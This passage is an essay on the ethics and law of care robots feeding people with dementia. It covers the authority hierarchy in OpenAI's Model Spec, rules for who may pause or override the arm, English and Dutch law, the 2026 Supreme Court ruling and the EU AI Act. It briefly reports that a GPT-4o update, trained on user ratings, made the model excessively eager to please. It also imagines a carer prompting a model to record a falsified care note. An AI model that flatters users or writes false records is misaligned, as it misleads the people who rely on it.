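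OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the higher level prevails in a conflict. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries. Developers, the businesses that build products on the model, direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within what developers allow, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A care home that writes the standing instructions for the arm acts as a developer, but a member of staff who tells the arm to carry on is a user.

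The hard rules at the top give users some protection against the business, because neither users nor developers can override them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi reports that the new version of these rules puts more emphasis on preventing breaches of the law and the exposure of private information. So a care home presumably couldn't order the model to publish Ruth's medical details. The lower levels contain principles that a user can explicitly override and guidelines that context alone can override.

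OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast him. The model should generally do it, because his request outranks its default policy against abuse. The user is giving up his own protection, whereas a carer who tells the arm to ignore head turns is giving up Anna's.

### Where Anna would stand

What follows is inferred from the Spec's general rules, which aren't written for feeding arms. Anna is neither a developer nor, in most homes, a user. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) called its assistant "a tool designed to empower users and developers" and also committed to minimizing harm. The 2026 version describes care as attending to the circumstances of those affected, and Anna is one of them. A model that followed it should notice that she is upset and tell the carer, and in a serious case it should refuse to continue. But her head turn would still be information about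 her circumstances, without the authority of an instruction.

OpenAI also moved the principle about controlling side effects from the top level to the user level. This may change little in practice, since users could already authorise many side effects. But if Anna's distress counts as a side effect of giving her lunch, the carer might be able to accept it on her behalf, within the rules on harm.

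When two instructions have the same authority, the later one wins, and this rule could cause more trouble when people share an account. thezvi discusses a user who tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check with her, and order the cake if she says she wants it despite her earlier instruction. That is reasonable for one person. But if Anna's daughter and the carer share an account, the carer, who speaks last at lunchtime, can override the daughter's limit of two offers by saying "ignore that and try again".

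If Anna were a user, the arm could not assume she agreed just because she would want lunch if she understood. The Spec warns models against treating a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. But the carer's next instruction would have the same authority as Anna's refusal and could override it by coming later. The developer should therefore write a rule at its own, higher level that no user can make the arm resume while Anna is refusing. The Spec also tells models not to get around a restriction by delegating the task, so the model shouldn't send another robot to feed her instead.

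According to thezvi, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, while the Spec emphasises principles and rules of action. If that is a fair description, a Claude model's response when a carer says "carry on" and Anna turns away would depend more on its judgement of what a decent helper should do. It might respond to her even if nobody had written a rule about people without accounts. The care home would also find it harder to predict what the model would do, so it would have to test the model with many such cases.

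Written rules need testing too. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively eager to please, although the Spec discouraged this. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A care robot trained on carers' ratings could develop a similar fault, because carers may rate it highly for finishing lunch on time, while Anna doesn't rate it.

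The Spec also changes. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the previous version was dated 18 August, ten weeks earlier. A manufacturer would do better to put a binding stop in the arm's controller, where neither a revised Spec nor a persuasive carer can change it through the language model.

### Why not average everyone's wishes?

A system could try to give each person some of what they want. Suppose they rate continuing with Anna's lunch from −10 (strongly against) to +10 (strongly for). Anna's head turn counts as −8, the carer and the daughter each give +3, and the manager gives +1. The average is −0.25, so the arm stops.

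Now Anna's son joins the account and also gives +3. The average rises to 0.4 and the arm feeds her, although her refusal has not changed. Under this method, each additional relative who worries about Anna's weight reduces her say over whether she is fed. The carer could also get her way without the son by exaggerating her +3 to +6, which would raise the average to 0.5.

A simple vote on whether to stop would remove the reason to exaggerate, but Anna would lose it by three to one. With more options, such as pausing or changing the food, people could again have a reason to exaggerate. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory shows that when a rule can produce three or more outcomes and no one person always gets their way, somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want.

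Tripling the weight of Anna's score would lower the average, with the son included, to −2. But enough anxious relatives could still outvote her, and nobody can say why the weight should be three rather than thirty. The others have real interests in the meal, since the daughter may lie awake worrying about her mother's weight and the carer has other people to feed, but only Anna would have to swallow the potato. If the daughter refused a spoonful of her own lunch, no one would average her refusal with her mother's opinion.

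Averaging is more reasonable for decisions that affect everybody similarly, such as how loudly a robot speaks in a shared dining room. It can also help when people are estimating what Anna wants. The 24 service providers who judged video clips in the study by Hogg and colleagues were more consistent as a group than as individuals. A system could therefore combine several carers' readings of a head turn, provided it asks them whether she is refusing, not whether they want her to eat.

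### When someone else knows best

One could object that this treats Anna as if she had formed her wishes alone. Kropf (2025) argues in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* that individualistic ideas of autonomy demand too much of people with dementia. If being autonomous means setting your own goals and pursuing them alone, Anna loses her autonomy as her memory fails. On a relational view, people form their values with others and remain themselves partly through those relationships. For instance, a nurse who values compassion has probably learned it from people close to her and influenced them in turn.

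Friends and relatives can help to preserve a person's autonomy by conveying wishes that she can no longer express. According to Kropf, they must find out what she would want, act on that and not simply on what seems best for her, and be able to justify the decision to others. To some extent, they must also set aside their own goals.

This view has much in its favour. The parent who knew that tapping on the settee meant "toilet" could speak for her daughter in a way no sensor could, and Anna's daughter may know that Anna has always turned to the window when someone mentions her husband. A rule that ignored such people for the sake of independence would leave the system with only camera footage to interpret Anna's behaviour. Kropf limits the discussion of robots to early dementia, when people can still mostly interact with them, but the argument for human interpreters seems stronger in later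 stages.

Kropf adds that relatives can convey a person's values partly because they often share them. This makes them better interpreters, but also makes it easier for them to mistake their own wishes for the person's. If Anna taught her daughter never to waste food, the daughter may sincerely believe that Anna would want to finish her plate.

A hurried carer has a more immediate conflict of interest. Suppose she has six people to feed when the arm raises an alarm. As in the earlier example, there is a 49% chance that Anna is refusing, and the arm can't continue unless that chance is below 5%. The carer glances over and says, "She's fine, carry on."

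How much weight the arm should give the carer's word depends on how often she would say it when Anna was refusing. Assume that she says it on 95% of the occasions when Anna wants the food. If she is attentive and says it on only 5% of the occasions when Anna is refusing, the chance that Anna is refusing falls to 4.7%, and the arm may continue. If she is so rushed that she says it on 60% of the occasions when Anna is refusing, the chance falls only to 37%. Even the carer who interprets Anna best on a quiet day could therefore be a poor interpreter on a short-staffed one.

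Caregivers want people to oversee care robots. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann et al., 2026) surveyed 298 caregivers online in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. Participants generally rated the robots positively, particularly for logistics and physically demanding work. They hoped for less work, lower risk and more autonomy for patients, but were concerned about dependability and the need for human oversight.

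Their concern is a good reason to keep a caregiver in charge of the arm. But a lighter workload and more autonomy for patients can conflict at lunchtime, when respecting a refusal takes a caregiver's time. The survey asked only caregivers, so it can't show how patients would want them to resolve this conflict.

The carer can reduce the conflict by checking her interpretation with Anna. If she thinks Anna was looking at a bird, she can wait until it has flown off, hold up the spoon and see whether Anna leans towards it. If Anna turns away again, the carer's explanation was probably wrong, even if she knows Anna well.

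### Who may start, pause, resume and override

The table below shows one possible arrangement for Anna's feeding arm. It is meant for discussion and doesn't come from any standard. The law may restrict overrides further or give someone a formal role in the decision.

| | Anna | Carer beside her | Family | Care home | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | By showing that she is willing | If Anna seems willing | If trained, present and Anna seems willing | Decides when the arm is available, but can't start it remotely | No |
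| Pause | Always, by any refusal signal | Always | Always | Always | Through safety limits and recalls |
| Resume | By showing that she is willing again | After checking that she is no longer refusing | Can advise, or resume if trained and present | Not from the office | No |
| Override | The refusal is hers | Never with the arm, and by hand only with authority | Can inform the decision | Names who may decide and reviews each case | Provides no override button |

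Ruth's table would be different. She can start and resume the arm with her switch, and nobody may override her just because they think she should eat more.

Anyone may pause the arm, but only some people may resume it. Suppose four people have access, and each would wrongly resume after one refusal in twenty. If all four may resume and their mistakes are independent, at least one will wrongly resume after about 19% of refusals, since 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19. If only one may resume, the figure is 5%. Giving more people a pause button increases needless pauses in the same way, but these are less serious because a needless pause usually delays Anna by a minute, while a wrong resumption puts a spoon in her mouth after she has refused it.

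This rule works badly in some cases. Ruth's brother might visit, decide that being fed by a machine is undignified and press pause. If only a trained carer could resume, he could stop her lunch against her wishes, so Ruth must be able to restart the arm herself at once. Anna's nephew might feel the same way and pause the arm on every visit, and Anna can't argue with him. A carer should then come and offer her the food by hand, so that the pause stops the machine without ending the meal.

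Monitoring is harder, because stopping isn't always the cautious choice. A visitor who pauses a fall detector could leave Anna on the bathroom floor unnoticed, and a visitor who is mistreating her would have a reason to pause the camera. Anna may still object to the camera herself. Staff should take that seriously, but they could cover the camera and sit with her instead of leaving her unattended. Pausing a monitor should therefore immediately alert someone who can take over.

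The resume button needs its own limits. A carer could pause the arm when it raises an alarm and restart it two seconds later without looking up, and she would technically have followed the rule. Having to stand beside Anna and offer the spoon once by hand before restarting the arm would take longer, but the carer would then have to see Anna's response.

### What to write down after an override

When someone continues care against a refusal, another person should be able to reconstruct what happened and judge whether continuing was necessary. For example, a washing robot might stop and a nurse might then decide to clean an infected wound by hand.

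| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the person did | Turned away, pushed the flannel twice, said "no" |
| What the system did | Stopped at 08.12 and called the nurse |
| Who decided, and on what authority | Nurse in charge, under the wound plan of 3 November |
| Why it could not wait | Soiled dressing and signs of infection |
| What staff tried first | Painkiller, 30-minute wait, a carer she likes |
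| What they did against the refusal | Cleaned and covered the wound in four minutes, left the rest of the wash |
| How she responded | Cried during the cleaning, calm by 09.10 |
| Staffing | Two carers for 14 residents, one fewer than planned |
| Who will review it | Her daughter and a manager from another unit |

The first entry should describe what Anna did. Words like "resistive" or "non-compliant" record only the nurse's opinion of it. The reason should also be specific to that morning, because busy staff will routinely tick "best interests" if the form offers it as a ready-made answer.

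Staffing is easy to leave out, but it can show whether urgency was the real reason for overriding a refusal. Suppose the home overrides four of 40 refusals on fully staffed days and 12 of 40 on days when it is short of a carer. A staff shortage doesn't make wounds more urgent, so the manager should look for another explanation. The short-staffed days might have fallen during an outbreak of illness. If there is no such explanation, the home is probably using force to save time.

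A carer who expects punishment for every override may stop recording overrides, so a unit that reports none deserves a visit too. The system can automatically record the time of the refusal and its own response, in a form that staff can add to but can't delete. If a language model drafts the rest of the note, a carer might tell it to write "washed, no concerns". The Spec's value of honesty, which covers being truthful about what the model knows and does, should lead an OpenAI model to object. The automatic entry would still show that Anna pushed the flannel away at 08.12.

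## What does the law say when a person without capacity objects?

In England, an apparent objection from a person without capacity is close to decisive in research, but in everyday care it is one of several things a carer must weigh. Anna's head turn would therefore have more legal force if a university were testing the feeding arm on her in a research project than if her care home were using the same arm every day. Since June 2026, an apparent objection has also been important evidence about whether a home is confining someone against her will.

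### An apparent objection to research

Section 33 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, forbids researchers to do anything to which a participant without capacity "appears to object", whether by resisting or in some other way. The only exception is for actions meant to protect him from harm or to reduce or prevent pain or discomfort. If he indicates in any way that he wants to leave the project, the researchers must withdraw him without delay, though they may continue a treatment if stopping it would put his health at significant risk. They must also assume that his interests outweigh those of science and society. Drug trials follow separate regulations.

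Because an appearance of objection is enough, Anna's head turn can stop the research even if she is only looking at a bird. The exception for preventing harm probably wouldn't let the researcher keep feeding her, because a carer can give her the same lunch with an ordinary spoon.

The Swedish study of transfers mentioned earlier, *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, followed a similar rule under Swedish law. The researchers filmed two women with Alzheimer's disease, aged 83 and 78. Any sign of unwillingness, spoken or not, would have ended the recording and removed the woman from the study. The physiotherapist with the camera stayed where the women could see her and asked carers who knew them well whether they had noticed any unease. Relatives couldn't consent on a woman's behalf. The researchers asked them only whether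 they opposed her taking part and how she would have reacted to the idea before her dementia became severe.

The researchers were there because the transfers were going badly. When two carers turned the 83-year-old in bed to fit a lifting sling, her whole body tensed and she cried out. The researchers had come to film her objections to being turned, but they would have had to stop if she was objecting to the camera, so they had to tell the two apart. Some of her resistance was also involuntary, because she had paratonia, a stiffening against being moved that is very common in severe dementia.

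The woman scored zero on both the Resistance-to-Care scale and a pain scale at the start, though the researchers rated her discomfort as high. Her discomfort fell after the carers began to hold her hands, tell her what was about to happen and wait before moving her. The median transfer time rose from 57 to 137 seconds. Twelve recordings of one woman can't show that this works in general, but it is worth testing because it added only 80 seconds.

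### Restraint in everyday care

Outside research, section 5 of the same Act protects a carer from liability if she has taken reasonable steps to establish whether Anna has capacity, and reasonably believes both that Anna lacks it and that the care is in Anna's best interests. In judging those interests, the carer must consider Anna's past and present wishes and feelings, as far as she can reasonably ascertain them. A head turn is evidence of a present feeling, so the carer can't ignore it, but she may weigh it against Anna's need for food.

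Section 6 adds conditions if the carer uses restraint. Restraint includes using or threatening force to do something the person resists, and restricting her movement whether or not she resists. The carer must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and it must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Holding Anna's wrists to clean an infected wound might meet these conditions, but holding them to finish lunch by one o'clock would not.

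Anna's resistance can therefore change how the law treats an act. Wiping her face while she sits calmly is ordinary care. If she pushes the flannel away and the carer holds her arm to continue, the carer needs the stricter justification.

Parliament wrote these sections with human carers in mind, and they fit a feeding arm badly. Protection depends on somebody's reasonable belief, and the arm has no beliefs. The belief would presumably have to be that of the carer who started the arm or the manager who chose its settings. A manager who set the arm in March to make five offers could hardly have had a reasonable belief about what Anna would need in November. This is an inference from the wording of the Act, but it is another reason to have a carer present when anyone decides to continue against a refusal.

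### The Dutch procedure

In the Netherlands, resistance to care can trigger a formal procedure under the Care and Coercion Act, which has covered people with dementia or an intellectual disability since January 2020. The Act lists several kinds of care, including giving food, fluids or medicine, restricting movement, supervising someone and limiting how they run their own life. If the person or their representative resists care on the list, that care becomes "involuntary care", even if staff see it as routine. Resistance can be non-verbal, so pushing away a spoon can count.

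If the person objects, staff may continue only to prevent serious harm, and only if nothing voluntary or less intrusive would work. The professional responsible for the care plan must consult colleagues, including one from another discipline, and a designated expert must approve the plan. The first period lasts three months at most. Extending it requires further expertise, eventually from outside the organisation. In an unforeseen emergency, staff can use a shorter written procedure for up to two weeks.

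If a person lacks capacity, staff must follow the procedure before they restrict her movement, lock her in or give her behaviour-altering drugs outside professional guidelines, even if she shows no resistance and her representative agrees. This gives some protection to people who freeze, whom a rule based only on resistance would miss.

The Dutch rules make it easier to stop than to continue. If Anna turns away and the carer puts the spoon down, she has received no involuntary care, so nothing needs approval. If the home wants to feed her anyway, it has to hold meetings. But this gives busy staff a reason to call a push "restlessness", which needs no meeting. A care system that recorded the push itself would make it harder to relabel.

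### The acid test of 2014

A care home may also control where Anna can go. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people from being deprived of their liberty without a lawful procedure and speedy access to a court. In English care homes and hospitals, this procedure is the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. According to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*, it involves two independent assessors, a representative for the person and a way to challenge the arrangements in the Court of Protection, which hears cases about people who lack capacity.

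In Cheshire West (2014), the UK Supreme Court decided who was entitled to these safeguards. The case concerned three people with learning disabilities, whom the court called P, MIG and MEG. A majority of the justices adopted an "acid test". A person without capacity to agree to her living arrangements was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and wasn't free to leave, even if she was happy there.

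The acid test was simple and covered a great many people. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that applications for authorisation rose dramatically after 2014. Under the test, Anna would almost certainly have counted as deprived of her liberty if staff always knew where she was and would have stopped her leaving.

### Why the Supreme Court changed its mind

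The 2026 case began with a proposal from Northern Ireland's health minister. He wanted to revise a code of practice so that people without capacity could consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. In 2025, the Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether this would be compatible with Article 5. On 2 June 2026, seven justices unanimously held that it would, and overruled Cheshire West. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) gives six ways in which the 2014 majority had gone wrong:

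1. Continuous supervision and control, with no freedom to leave, are relevant but not enough. A court must consider the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff apply them.
2. A person's compliance or lack of objection can be relevant to whether anyone is confining her at all.
3. The setting matters. Someone living in her own home is in a different position from someone in a cell.
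4. So does the person's condition, because Article 5 concerns restrictions that others impose, not limits caused by an illness or disability.
5. The purpose of a restriction can matter too.
6. Lacking the legal capacity to decide where to live isn't the same as being unable to give "valid consent" to living there.

The justices thought that the European Court of Human Rights had never adopted an acid test and was unlikely to correct the British court. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) explains that public authorities can't appeal to the European court, so a council that thought the test too broad had nowhere to take its complaint.

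The 2014 majority wanted vulnerable people to have regular independent reviews. The justices in 2026 understood this but didn't consider it a good reason to stretch the meaning of "deprived of liberty". They pointed out that other laws protect people in care.

### Consent without capacity

To give valid consent in this sense, a person needs a basic awareness of her living arrangements, enough "to know and communicate whether they are happy or unhappy with them". She doesn't have to understand or weigh up the alternatives. If Anna knows roughly where she is and shows that she likes it there, her attitude can mean that Article 5 doesn't apply to the arrangement, even if she would fail every part of a capacity test.

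Consent may also be tacit. Kelly and her co-authors quote a passage that lets others infer consent from someone in a secure care home if she has a practical understanding of her situation and a realistic opportunity to object, but doesn't object. But the justices wrote elsewhere that mere compliance or acquiescence may not be enough, and that it carries less weight if she is taking sedatives that could suppress an objection. These passages are compatible, but a manager who wants to avoid paperwork will probably prefer the first.

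If the circumstances suggest confinement and the person shows that she doesn't accept them, she will usually count as deprived of her liberty. If there is serious doubt about her attitude, nobody should infer valid consent. Uncertainty therefore counts against the people who want to rely on her agreement. The rule for pausing an assistive arm has a similar asymmetry, although a court, unlike the arm, doesn't put a number on serious doubt.

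The justices' own examples show how much depends on interpretation. MEG lived in a small residential home, took tranquillisers and had outbursts, and staff sometimes physically restrained her. The justices nevertheless considered her happy enough there to have consented, and didn't think the medication had stopped her forming a view. They may have been right, since someone can like her home and still lose her temper in it, but another observer could have taken the outbursts as protests. The justices left open whether P had been deprived of his liberty.

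The justices took a different approach to people who can't form or express any view about leaving. Kelly and colleagues describe a 12-year-old girl with profound disabilities who was under constant supervision and couldn't physically leave or form a wish to do so. According to the justices, nobody was depriving her of liberty, because her condition kept her there. They reasoned the same way about people in a minimally conscious state. For such people, silence doesn't have to count as consent, because Article 5 is unlikely to apply.

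### Confinement and treatment are separate questions

The ruling concerns confinement. Family Action's *Recognising a Deprivation of Liberty* points out that the Mental Capacity Act's requirements haven't changed, so carers still need valid consent or legal authority for care and treatment. If Anna smiles in her armchair and seems comfortable, that may help to show that the home isn't depriving her of liberty, but it doesn't permit anyone to put a spoon in her mouth when she turns away.

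Her refusal of a spoonful doesn't show that she wants to leave either. She might dislike the arm, the potato or the carer but still like her room. Repeated refusals during washing and meals would be more worrying, particularly if she also tried to open the front door. Even if she consents to living there, a camera in her bedroom may still interfere with her right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention.

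### What the charities fear

Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, which intervened in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". In a joint statement quoted by Local Government Lawyer, they warned that removing independent checks, advocacy and automatic access to legal aid would make abuse and neglect easier to miss. Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, told the International Bar Association that others might misinterpret people who communicate without words. He also feared that people would seem to consent because they were under pressure or afraid of the carers they depended on.

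The justices rejected the charities' argument that, because wishes are so hard to read in some cases, nobody should rely on a lack of objection in any case. They thought this was too crude, and that it was disrespectful to disregard the views of people who can express them because others can't. They also noted that needless assessments intrude on people's private lives. *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, reproduces a passage in which they acknowledge that some people communicate only through sounds or gestures, and that care providers can misuse sedatives, restraint devices and electronic monitoring.

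Wells (2026) argues in *The Discipline of Reasons* that the court's ruling may have permitted the violation of a constitutional right, dating back to Magna Carta, not to be detained except by the law of the land. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's index, *Commentary on the UK Supreme Court case about deprivation of liberty*, includes one article that welcomes a return to common sense and another that asks whether the judgment is common sense or agony.

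The court gives a good answer to the claim that nobody's contentment should count, but a weaker one to the question of who will notice a mistake. Under the new approach, if staff wrongly record Anna as content, that record can be the reason no outside assessor visits, even though an assessor might have discovered the mistake. The rule about serious doubt protects her only if somebody in the home has that doubt. But the old test sent assessors to many people who were plainly happy, which probably delayed visits to some who weren't.

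### How officials tell staff to apply it

Guidance for England followed on 15 June. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) lists behaviour and circumstances that may indicate an objection, such as trying to leave, refusing care and pushing staff away. It also includes hiding medicine from someone who objects to taking it, and using sedatives to manage behaviour where they affect the person's ability to object. So a tablet crushed into Anna's yoghurt could be evidence that she objects, even though she swallows it without protest.

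The department advises staff to ask how they know what a person understands and wants, as well as whether she complies. They should speak to her family, read her notes and visit more than once if necessary. If she seems content on some days but not others, or if staff are unsure whether she is objecting, they should refer the case to the local authority or the Court of Protection.

Northern Ireland's guidance is stricter about silence. In *What does deprivation of liberty mean following the UK Supreme Court judgment* (2026), the Department of Health states that "Contentment is not the same as consent", and that passivity or a lack of objection isn't enough. It tells assessors to watch for learned compliance, fear of consequences and distress masked as cooperation, and to arrange to review any consent over time.

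### The first cases

In the early judgments, objection often decided the outcome. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Unlawful deprivation of liberty and the retrospective effect of AGNI* (2026) notes that judges have relied heavily on objection. In a later case, discussed below, Judge Tindal set out a spectrum of examples.

| Person | Attitude and setting | Deprived of liberty? |
|---|---|---|
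| MIG | Happy in a foster placement | No |
| Mustafa | Happy at a special school | No |
| AR | Neither clearly objecting nor clearly consenting to a supervised placement | No |
| RF | Objecting to a secure placement far from his family | Yes |
| ST | A teenager strongly objecting to a secure unit | Yes |

The Court of Protection's *AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* (2026) concerned a 25-year-old man with autism and a moderate to severe learning disability. His restrictions, listed in the case note *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)*, included one-to-one support day and night, two staff on outings, locked outside doors, a locked garden gate and physical intervention. Judge Burrows decided that this was not confinement under Article 5. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026), he relied on AR's need for close supervision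 and limits on his movement wherever he lived.

Burrows was uneasy about the approach he had to apply. He warned that comparing care with a prison cell could make a highly restrictive regime look harmless because it had no bars on the windows and staff used homely words for it. Technology could also make restrictions look harmless. A door that doesn't open for Anna looks less like imprisonment than a guard does, though it keeps her in just as effectively. Judges can still ask about restrictions of this kind. Loomes-Quinn (2026), who observed another hearing, reports that Senior Judge Hilder ordered an itemised list of a person's restrictions, specifically including any CCTV monitoring.

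In *TW v Worcestershire County Council*, TW had repeatedly objected to living in her care home. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) explains that she mostly directed her objections at people outside the home, not at the staff she saw every day. A very experienced assessor had concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty, but hadn't been able to engage with her. The council took a neutral position after its own social worker gave a fuller account. Judge Tindal considered AR's case the closest on the facts, with the important difference that AR had made no clear objection. TW's case shows that asking only the carers can miss an objection, because a resident may be polite to them and tell everyone else that she wants to go home.

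*Sheffield Teaching Hospitals v AB* concerned a pregnant 17-year-old with a severe learning disability, autism and a visual impairment. Everyone agreed that a caesarean section was in her best interests. A doctor had tried to find out what she thought, but the judge refused to treat her response as agreement. AB usually shows what she wants by reacting to what is happening rather than by discussing it beforehand. *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) reports that the judge concluded only that AB "has not yet expressed any objection" and that she has a very limited understanding of the operation.

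The judge also considered the plan to sedate AB on the way to theatre. If doctors had been sedating her because she strongly objected to the operation, they might well have been depriving her of her liberty. But the purpose here was to spare her distress in unfamiliar surroundings. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on someone correctly working out why she would be distressed.

AB's case is closest to that of someone facing a care robot. If Anna can object only once the spoon is in front of her, a carer can't rely at lunch on agreement she gave that morning. Reeds' *The First Reported Judgment After the Supreme Court’s Decision in AGNI* reports that in an earlier case about moving a woman from supported living to a family home, Judge Owens likewise thought that whether the move would deprive her of liberty "would largely depend on P's reaction".

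### When software reports that someone is content

The new approach gives care homes a reason to collect evidence of contentment, and software that claims to read emotions can produce a lot of it. A home could show an assessor a chart showing that a camera had classified Anna as "content" for 94% of the month, and argue that she had given tacit consent. This risk is inferred from how the test works and is not known to have occurred.

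Such a chart would be poor evidence. Valid consent requires Anna to have some awareness of her living arrangements, and a smile at a song does not show whether she knows that the front door is locked. A person can also look calm because they are sedated or have given up. If staff labelled the software's training data, the chart may repeat their view of her while appearing to be independent evidence.

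Even a fairly good classifier might add little information. Suppose that 20 of 100 residents object to living in a home. The software labels 90% of the residents who accept living there as "content", but also 60% of those who object, because many of them sit quietly. That makes 72 residents who accept living there and 12 who don't. One in seven of the "content" residents therefore objects, compared with one in five of all residents. A month of readings wouldn't make the label much more accurate if the same quietness caused the error every day.

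Records of objection would be more useful. A door sensor might show that Anna tries to leave at three every morning, when only one carer is awake. Attempts to leave come first on the English department's list. She might be looking for the toilet, so the record wouldn't show what she wants, but it would give staff good reason to ask her, and to refer her case if they were still unsure. A home could reasonably use software to find reasons to doubt a resident's consent, but not to conclude that the resident consents.

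### Will and preferences

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities sets stricter requirements for anyone who decides for somebody else. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them the support they need to exercise it. Safeguards must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, and include regular review by an independent body. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention but not made it part of domestic law.

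In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the UN committee that monitors the treaty says states should replace systems in which others decide for disabled people with systems that support them in deciding. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on an assessment of her best interests.

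The two standards often lead to the same choice of lunch. Under the best-interests standard, Anna's carer can weigh her dislike of potato against its calories. Under the committee's standard, the carer tries to work out what Anna is communicating, using what people know about her tastes, habits and values. Calories matter only as far as Anna would care about them, so if she clearly refuses, the carer can't overrule her on the grounds that the food would do her good.

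Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights*, objected that the committee's position could harm the people it is supposed to protect. Someone in a severe mental health crisis could lose her health or her life if nobody is allowed to decide for her. Szmukler (2019), in *"Capacity", "Best Interests", "Will and Preferences" and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, takes a person's will to mean her deeply held and fairly stable commitments, and her preferences to mean what she is inclined towards now. He points out that the two can conflict, and that an instruction to respect both doesn't settle which should prevail.

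Supporters of the committee can fairly answer that the best-interests standard has long allowed professionals to substitute their own values for the disabled person's. The committee's standard at least requires carers to justify a decision by reference to Anna. But somebody still has to interpret what Anna wants, and a relative may mistake her own wishes for Anna's.

The Supreme Court's critics and defenders could both appeal to Article 12. The justices gave more weight to the views of people without capacity, which is close to the article's spirit. But they also reduced the number of people who receive an independent review, which the convention treats as a safeguard for a person's will and preferences.

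### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

None of this law regulates the software that reads Anna's face. The European Union's AI Act regulates software of this kind, though it doesn't apply to a care home in England. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes measurements of the face, voice or movement. According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, the definition excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression or gesture, such as a smile or a movement of the head, unless the system uses this to infer an emotion.

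An arm that stops when it detects Anna turning her head is therefore probably outside the definition, while software that labels her "content" is inside it. An arm that reports "refusing" is harder to classify, because a refusal is arguably an intention. This gives developers another reason to have the arm respond to what Anna does without inferring how she feels.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is a workplace, so a manager may not use the cameras to check whether carers are cheerful. The ban doesn't protect Anna, who lives there. It could apply to a European version of the Japanese school project if the software inferred pupils' emotions for teaching rather than for medical or safety reasons.

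The Act classes permitted emotion recognition systems as high-risk, with a limited exemption for those that pose no significant risk. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, and make the system accurate enough for its purpose and open to human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, which can include medical devices. The duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly.

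A separate duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them was due to start on 2 August 2026. A notice by the door may be enough for a visitor, but Anna may not be able to read or remember it. Even if she understands it, the duty only requires informing her, not asking whether she agrees. Data protection law may require a further legal basis for recording her face.

The high-risk rules also require that a human overseer can bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. In a care home, the overseer would normally be a member of staff. The Act doesn't require anyone to give Anna a stop button or to treat her head turn as a stop command.

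## What if the refusal contradicts what the person wanted before?

In England, the Mental Capacity Act requires Anna's carers to consider both her past and her present wishes, but it doesn't rank one above the other. Suppose Anna wrote soon after her diagnosis that she would rather be fed by a machine than by a stranger, but now she turns away from the machine's spoon. Or suppose she wrote that no machine should ever feed her, but now she opens her mouth for one. In both cases, the carers will have to go against either her past wishes or her present ones.

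### Dworkin and the earlier self

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a competent person's decisions keep their authority after she develops severe dementia. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who liked peanut butter sandwiches and read mystery novels without following the plot. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. If she then caught pneumonia, doctors would have to choose between following the document and treating a woman who was enjoying her life.

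Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interests. Experiential interests are in things people enjoy for how they feel, such as a good meal. Critical interests are in things people think make their lives better as a whole, such as being a good parent or staying independent. He thought critical interests mattered more, and that a person still has them when she can no longer remember them.

Dworkin's other premise was that people have a right to autonomy because making their own choices lets them shape their lives according to their own values. He argued that someone with severe dementia still wants things but can no longer shape her life in this way, so her present wishes don't carry the authority of autonomy. Her earlier decision still has that authority, which he called precedent autonomy.

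The strongest objection is that Margo would lose a life she enjoys for the sake of values she no longer knows she had. Dworkin accepted that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but he thought treating her would still violate her autonomy.

### Dresser and the person who is here now

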